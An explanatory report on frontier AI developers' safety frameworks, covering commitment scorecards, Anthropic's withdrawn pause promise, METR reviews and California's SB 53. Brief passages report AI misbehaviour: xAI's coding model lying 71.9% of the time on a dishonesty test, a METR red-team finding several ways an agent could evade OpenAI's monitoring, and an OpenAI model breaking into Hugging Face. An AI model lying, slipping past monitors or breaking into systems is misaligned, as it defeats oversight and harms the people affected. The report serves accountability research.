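| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Signed later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that six of the companies in the right-hand column had not published a framework despite committing to do so. The paper does not mention IBM or Samsung, so the evidence against those two is weaker.

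The Seoul commitments probably led to some of these documents. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, and the total rose to 12 over the following 16 months. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the summit. The EU's AI Act also became law in 2024, and developers need a framework to follow the accompanying code of practice. Some companies may have written their frameworks as much to prepare for the EU's rules as to keep their word.

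xAI shows why a count of published documents is a generous measure. It released a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version only in August, six months after the deadline, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies.

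Some frameworks also lacked things that the signatories had promised to include. METR found that nine of the 12 included capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Cohere's gave neither kind of halting condition, although the strongest part of the Seoul commitments was a promise to stop if the risk became too great.

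### How good are the frameworks?

A company can publish a framework on time but promise very little in it. Stelling and colleagues, working at the safety nonprofit SaferAI, judged what each of the 12 frameworks committed its company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria formed four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider".

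Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI's with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard, based on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a promise. The 54% is a fairer target because every commitment behind it already appears in some developer's framework. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best existing commitments would earn 75% but the median framework earned 20%. For example, companies could appoint a senior executive to oversee risk without any scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic described such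 a post in detail.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No framework described a convincing process for finding kinds of danger the company had not already listed. This vagueness makes a breach hard to prove, as with the hypothetical Company Q.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not whether companies followed them. A company that ignored its own excellent framework would still score well, and careful staff would not make up for a thin one. This helps explain why Meta scored 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, which assessed a broader range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

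### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover both promises and conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to June 3. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It came from public material and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

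Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with more outside testers. The highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, was a D+.

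The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally. A company could deserve this criticism without breaking any promise in its current framework.

A low grade in the index can have little to do with broken promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no pledge by publishing no framework. Mistral and Z.ai did sign, but two years later the institute was still urging both to publish one. The institute also grades companies on matters they made no promises about, such as military work and whether they endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. It also gives companies credit for answering its questionnaire.

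The table compares the three assessments for companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Quality of framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
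| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic rank near the top in all three assessments, so their lead is unlikely to be an accident of one scoring method. But the assessments are not fully independent, because the institute judged safety frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, and all three reward companies that publish a lot. OpenAI's 83% reflects promises with some public evidence behind them, while its 33% reflects how its framework compares with an ideal, so the drop does not mean that its conduct got worse.

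### Google and the missing Gemini report

In two disputes in 2025, outsiders tried to hold a company to a particular promise. On March 25, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises in Seoul.

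Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, also said that Google had not yet published the model card because the release was "experimental", and that it would do so when the model was ready for its full launch. But according to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

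Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On April 28, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the delay suggested Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished the tests but now held back results until a model was available to everyone. People outside the company could not tell which explanation was true.

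In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose which outside testers it used and when. Google DeepMind said that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

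Google has a reasonable defence on the delay, because neither set of commitments gave a deadline and a report published a month late has still been published. But the promise was meant to let people judge a model's risks, and a report is much less useful for that once hundreds of millions of people have the model. For the same reason, the "experimental" label is a poor excuse.

The lawmakers' complaint about outside testing was stronger. Google had promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. In April, it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after release, and it named three private testers. Google thus took about five months to give the promised explanation, and the institute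 could not find problems before the public got the model. Google was probably not obliged to let the institute test the model before release, though, because the Seoul text asked companies to consider outside evaluations only where appropriate.

Other companies acted similarly. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models performed better. The White House commitments give that argument some support, since they covered only models more powerful than earlier ones. Google could hardly have made the same argument about a model it advertised as the best available. PauseAI's British director said the group focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

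### xAI and the dishonesty limit

The xAI dispute concerned a limit that the company set, in the framework it published in August 2025, on how often its models could lie on MASK. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will state things that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. As Gallagher describes the rule, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week after publishing the framework, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time.

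xAI's answer was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this. A programmer who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care how the model answers loaded questions, and a general test of honesty may predict little about the quality of its code. However, xAI had adopted the test to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater for a coding model that acts on its own, since it can change files and run programs while a person is not watching.

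The release broke xAI's rule unless the framework already exempted coding models. Even if the exemption was sensible, xAI should have written it down before it knew the test result, because a company that can decide afterwards which models a test applies to can exempt any model that fails.

xAI's framework had scored only 16% for quality, yet this part of it was unusually precise. If the company had promised to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", Gallagher could not have shown that it missed the target by almost 22 percentage points. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. That could mean that xAI had begun to take its threshold seriously, or that it had worked on the model until it passed the test.

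## What happens to a promise when keeping it becomes costly?

xAI left its limit on dishonesty in place and released a model that exceeded it. Anthropic changed its rule before the hardest test arrived. In February 2026 it withdrew a promise to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe. Gallagher calls the policy that contained this promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made.

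### The conditional rule of 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could build a model but not protect it to the required level, it would pause training or delay the release.

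The procedure worked like this:

1. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing.
2. The tests would trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model narrowly escaped the trigger at 1 unit of effective compute, Anthropic would test again at 4 units, and the danger would begin at about 6.
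3. If a test triggered and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the new security was in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

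The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it would not use other companies' dangerous models to justify its own. It might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

However, Anthropic's board could amend any of this, so the promise to pause depended on the board choosing not to change it.

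### A promise kept, with some loosening

Anthropic kept the promise when the cost was moderate. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, so it activated the level 3 safeguards. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, describes the work this required. Engineers had to make the classifiers cheap enough to run on every relevant request, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners selling the model had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without the policy or one very much like it.

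Even here, Anthropic's performance was weaker than it looked at the time. In August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary.

Anthropic had also been relaxing the rules around the promise, though there was a technical argument for each change. After the first year, it reported completing one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that haste made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3, it exempted level 3 security from having to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

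### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, developers of the most capable models should be able to make a strong case that even users backed by a leading state could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also drops the general duty to pause.

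Two kinds of document replace it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safety work, and Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger that remains after safeguards. They cover all public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk.

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

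### Promises that depend on competitors

The policy still contains a promise to delay, but whether it applies depends on Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary.

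In terms of the two-firm game, Anthropic has promised to use safeguards if its rival does, or if it has no rival. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competition most discourages caution. The July version of the policy still included the appendix with these promises.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 also has a clause about competitors. The table compares it with three versions of Anthropic's policy.

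| Policy | What a competitor must do | What the company may or must do then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Ordinary competition does not count; only an extreme emergency does | May loosen its rules substantially, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and so pose a serious risk to the world | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
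| OpenAI, 2025 | Release an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if it announces this, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Be far behind, or have strong safeguards | Must delay a highly capable model if it cannot contain the risk or match its competitors' precautions |

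OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI has to wait for an actual release, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast of one. But staying "more protective" than a company with no safeguards is easy. Both clauses treated strong safeguards as the default and a careless competitor as the exception. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reverses that default for delays, so Anthropic is now committed to a delay only if it first finds that conditions are favourable.

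OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that some of them had cited competitors' conduct, and it urged Google DeepMind to reverse its change.

### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons

Karnofsky led the rewrite and takes significant responsibility for it. One of his arguments is that the promise to pause distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop or slow down, at great cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wished the company were not in that position.

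Another problem was that the 2023 policy assumed a test would show when a model became dangerous. In biology, Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company paused in this "grey zone", the public would mostly think it was raising a false alarm.

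The higher levels were also out of reach. People at Anthropic generally understood level 4 to require security that could stop state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought models needing such security could arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

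Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Gallagher.

Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is the most revealing, because it applies to any company that grades itself. The more a finding would burden the company, the more reason the company has not to make it. Removing the burden makes candour easier, but it also means that a frank report of serious danger no longer obliges the company to act on it. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would presumably reject that too, since he also thinks pausing would usually be a mistake.

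### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky says Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and that a voluntary industry pause was never a main goal. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had already warned that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks, and METR's original proposal had an escape clause for cases where careless developers rushed ahead. But a company was supposed to use that clause only after exhausting the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation, and it was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

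In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says that Anthropic employees stated more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. Another commenter says people relied on the promise when they chose careers. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in such claims but that he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

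Anthropic's own words support the critics. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In version 1.0, Anthropic also rejected the excuse that competitors were doing the same. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. The company followed its amendment procedure, so it did not breach the policy, but it withdrew a commitment it had encouraged people to rely on.

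The best defence of the change is that one company's pause might achieve little. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky also denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of problem in the two-firm game, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But a competitor in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. Karnofsky's argument against acting alone does not settle the important question of whether those companies would accept a rule that bound everyone.

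The defence also leaves out Anthropic's own claim that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If so, one company's promise can achieve something by example even if its pause would not, and a retreat may be just as easy to copy. Version 3.0 did not cause the whole retreat, though, because OpenAI's clause came first.

Gallagher notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They expected investors and suppliers of computing power to force them to do so. Karnofsky's account fits the prediction about timing but gives less support to their explanation, since he describes pressure inside the company and never mentions investors demanding a change.

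### What the Risk Reports have delivered

The new documents contain substantive disclosures. Anthropic's second Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists some of the failures that Anthropic's report covers, including a case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had less reason to publish such findings, because some could have forced it to stop work.

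Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR assessed the section of the company's first risk report on whether models could automate research. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Anthropic commissioned the review although its policy did not yet require one.

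On October 20, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would therefore have been too reassured. METR's conclusion will also become outdated quickly, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities.

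A third METR study, released on November 5, matters most for judging the dropped promise. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

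That conclusion is debatable. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.6 times as fast. METR's baseline also differs from the years named in the policy. But if Cotra is right, the two policies have very different consequences. Version 2.2 required at least level 4 security for such a model, and Anthropic would have had to restrict further training if it could not meet that standard. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must get an outside review if its report is heavily redacted, and must delay only if its competitors are far behind or careful. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause less than nine months before an informed outsider thought it would have applied.

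Anthropic redacted much of the November study, including the analysis of what might slow progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could help others go faster. He promised a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

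### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies gave outsiders much closer access that autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

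In an earlier exercise at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research used such access to spend three weeks testing how the company monitored its own AI agents. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company may have already planned this change, but outsiders would not have known about the gap without the exercise.

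The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and it can publish an alarming report but cannot stop a training run. Conrad Stosz now works at Transluce, one of the assessors OpenAI chose. He told the Associated Press in September, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that it was unclear whether embedded evaluators could investigate thoroughly without compromising their independence.

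### The restricted release of Mythos

Companies have also accepted costs that no law or court order imposed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model could write working attacks on the software flaws it found, without human guidance and sometimes for less than $50 a run. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

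The Responsible Scaling Policy does not explain the decision well. Version 3.0 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised only to study cyber risks and consider limiting access. It could therefore have released Mythos to everyone in April without breaking a promise about hacking.

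Government pressure is not a good explanation either. The order that set up a federal review of frontier models came in June, and the government suspended Fable 5 only after its release. Liability is more plausible, since criminals could have used Mythos against thousands of companies, and the victims might have sued. Commercial interest also made restraint easier, because Anthropic could still offer the model to selected organisations and a company with a lead loses less by waiting.

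In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei counts the delay among several decisions that cost Anthropic money, while acknowledging that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. Anthropic most likely accepted the delay because it could see a specific and immediate danger that everyone would have blamed it for, and could avoid it at a loss it could bear. Those conditions were missing for the promise to pause, which concerned uncertain dangers and might have set Anthropic back years.

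### OpenAI's reported pause

There is less evidence about OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models. The Associated Press story that mentions the pause does not say how long it lasted or what ended it, so what OpenAI lost by pausing is unknown. OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, which suggests that OpenAI did not want to stop alone for long.

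OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois mentioned the pause in September but did not attribute it to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had begun rewriting in August. The most likely causes are fear of liability and government pressure together, though the public evidence is not enough to tell which mattered more. One of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, exposing the company to lawsuits, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an investigation. The Future of Life Institute reports that the government had also restricted OpenAI's Sol model, as it had Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a second breach would have alarmed investors.

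Anthropic's postponement of its next big training run from November to January is easier to assess because it has dates. Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown and would have looked insincere if the company had done nothing. A recent promise by a chief executive may have influenced the company more than the older written one. But a delay of about six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the pause, perhaps of years, that the old policy might have required.

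Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence that a company can put its principles before its interests. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Government pressure and immediate commercial interest both favoured giving in, although Anthropic may have hoped that refusing would attract customers and staff.

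## Has putting safety frameworks into law changed what developers do?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. So far it has more clearly changed what large developers write down than how they test and release models. It also created a channel for confidential reports to the state, though outsiders cannot yet see what has been reported. The law probably did not require developers to report most of the year's known incidents, and when California sued a developer over them, it relied on older laws.

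Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). More evidence is available now, though less than one might expect from a transparency law.

### New documents and confidential filings

Much of what developers published in 2026 was not new. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Act formalised practices "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The table compares the Act's main duties, as summarised in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), with what developers did before.

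| Document | Before 2026 | Under SB 53 | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Voluntary | Compulsory for large developers, with a yearly review | Anyone |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Voluntary, and sometimes weeks late | Compulsory by the time of release | Anyone |
| Report of a critical safety incident | No state system | Compulsory for every frontier developer | State officials |
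| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | No state system | Compulsory for large developers, normally every three months | State officials |

The biggest change is that large developers must now file confidential summaries with California's Office of Emergency Services about the dangers of models that only their own staff are using. California did not require this before 2026. On the normal schedule, each large developer would have filed about three summaries by the end of September, but the office is not known to have released a count.

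No official incident figures are known either. The office's first anonymised report is due in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that in early 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers interim contact details. It also lists "discover" among the terms the Act leaves undefined, although developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

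The duties most likely to have changed developers' behaviour are therefore the ones outsiders cannot check. That matters because SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026). Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 tries to ease that dilemma by letting companies design their own safeguards but requiring them to disclose the supporting evidence, so that later laws can be better informed.

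The Carnegie report says this approach also empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the Act contains no systematic way to verify those claims, leaving enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year fits Americans for Responsible Innovation's description better. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI and Google of departing from their frameworks, based on the companies' own documents. No official is known to have ruled on either accusation.

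In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still discussing which companies such a policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail may matter most, because a company can break its framework only if the framework commits it to something.

### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with the Act and other regulations. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says this policy reflects what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

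Gallagher, of the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's legal document "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This criticism was fair for biological weapons in December 2025, when the voluntary policy still required specified safeguards or a pause. If Anthropic had switched off its weapons classifiers, outsiders could have pointed to a broken promise. Under the legal document, as Gallagher describes it, Anthropic would have to assess the model's risk tier but would not have to apply any particular safeguard.

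Anthropic says the compliance framework explains its "approach to mitigations". That doesn't contradict Gallagher, because a company can explain its approach and still leave itself free to decide what to do in each case.

Anthropic's legal document covers cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy largely leaves out. The legal document sorts models into tiers for cyberattacks, for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, for sabotage by AI systems, and for loss of control. The voluntary policy had no cyber threshold before or after its February 2026 revision. However, the legal document contains less on what the company must do about a danger.

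The difference on biological weapons has since narrowed, because Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy. In December, it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. About two months later, it openly withdrew its promise to pause. The Act did not prevent this, because the promise was in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic had kept separate from its legal duties.

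Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will mainly check whether companies follow their own rules, so the public may learn little from them if those rules are vague.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* describes this framework as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's safety programme, while the Preparedness Framework continues to go further. The new framework covers cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out procedures for reporting on models, managing security, responding to incidents and consulting outside experts.

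OpenAI published a document designed to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. It released the document on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, the state's frontier safety bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The company had endorsed the bill and described the three states' laws as the beginnings of a de facto national framework. The document supports that argument, so OpenAI had a political reason to publish it as well as a legal one.

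Mondaq calls the document voluntary, while Nolan treats it as the text that an attorney general could enforce. The difference would matter in court because a strict promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would be harder to enforce under SB 53 if OpenAI could show that the Frontier Governance Framework was the one it had published to comply with the law.

Nolan lists no separate compliance document for Google DeepMind. If Google also relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, it cannot put its stricter promises in a document that the Act does not cover, but it would have more reason to avoid making them.

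### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. It had not yet published its compliance document. The Midas Project alleged that the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If so, the release probably also broke SB 53.

According to Gallagher, a High rating for cybersecurity should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

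OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a misaligned model can do more harm if it can work alone for days. But if the safeguards apply only once the company has found long-range autonomy, and it cannot measure it reliably, the safeguards might never apply. Applying them until OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy would be safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

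California's attorney general is not known to have taken any action over the release. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to argue in its defense that it had interpreted its own rule reasonably and in good faith. In this case, mandatory transparency only gave outsiders enough information to start a dispute, and nobody was responsible for settling it before customers received the model. The American Enterprise Institute argues that such transparency does more, by holding developers to their safety commitments.

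The February dispute concerned much the same danger as the Hugging Face attack in July, that a model skilled at hacking would act against its developer's intentions. Nobody can say whether stronger safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex would have prevented the attack.

### The dispute over Deep Think

Google's dispute was over when an improved model needs new tests. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score 2.7 times as high looks like a material increase.

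When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that people had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

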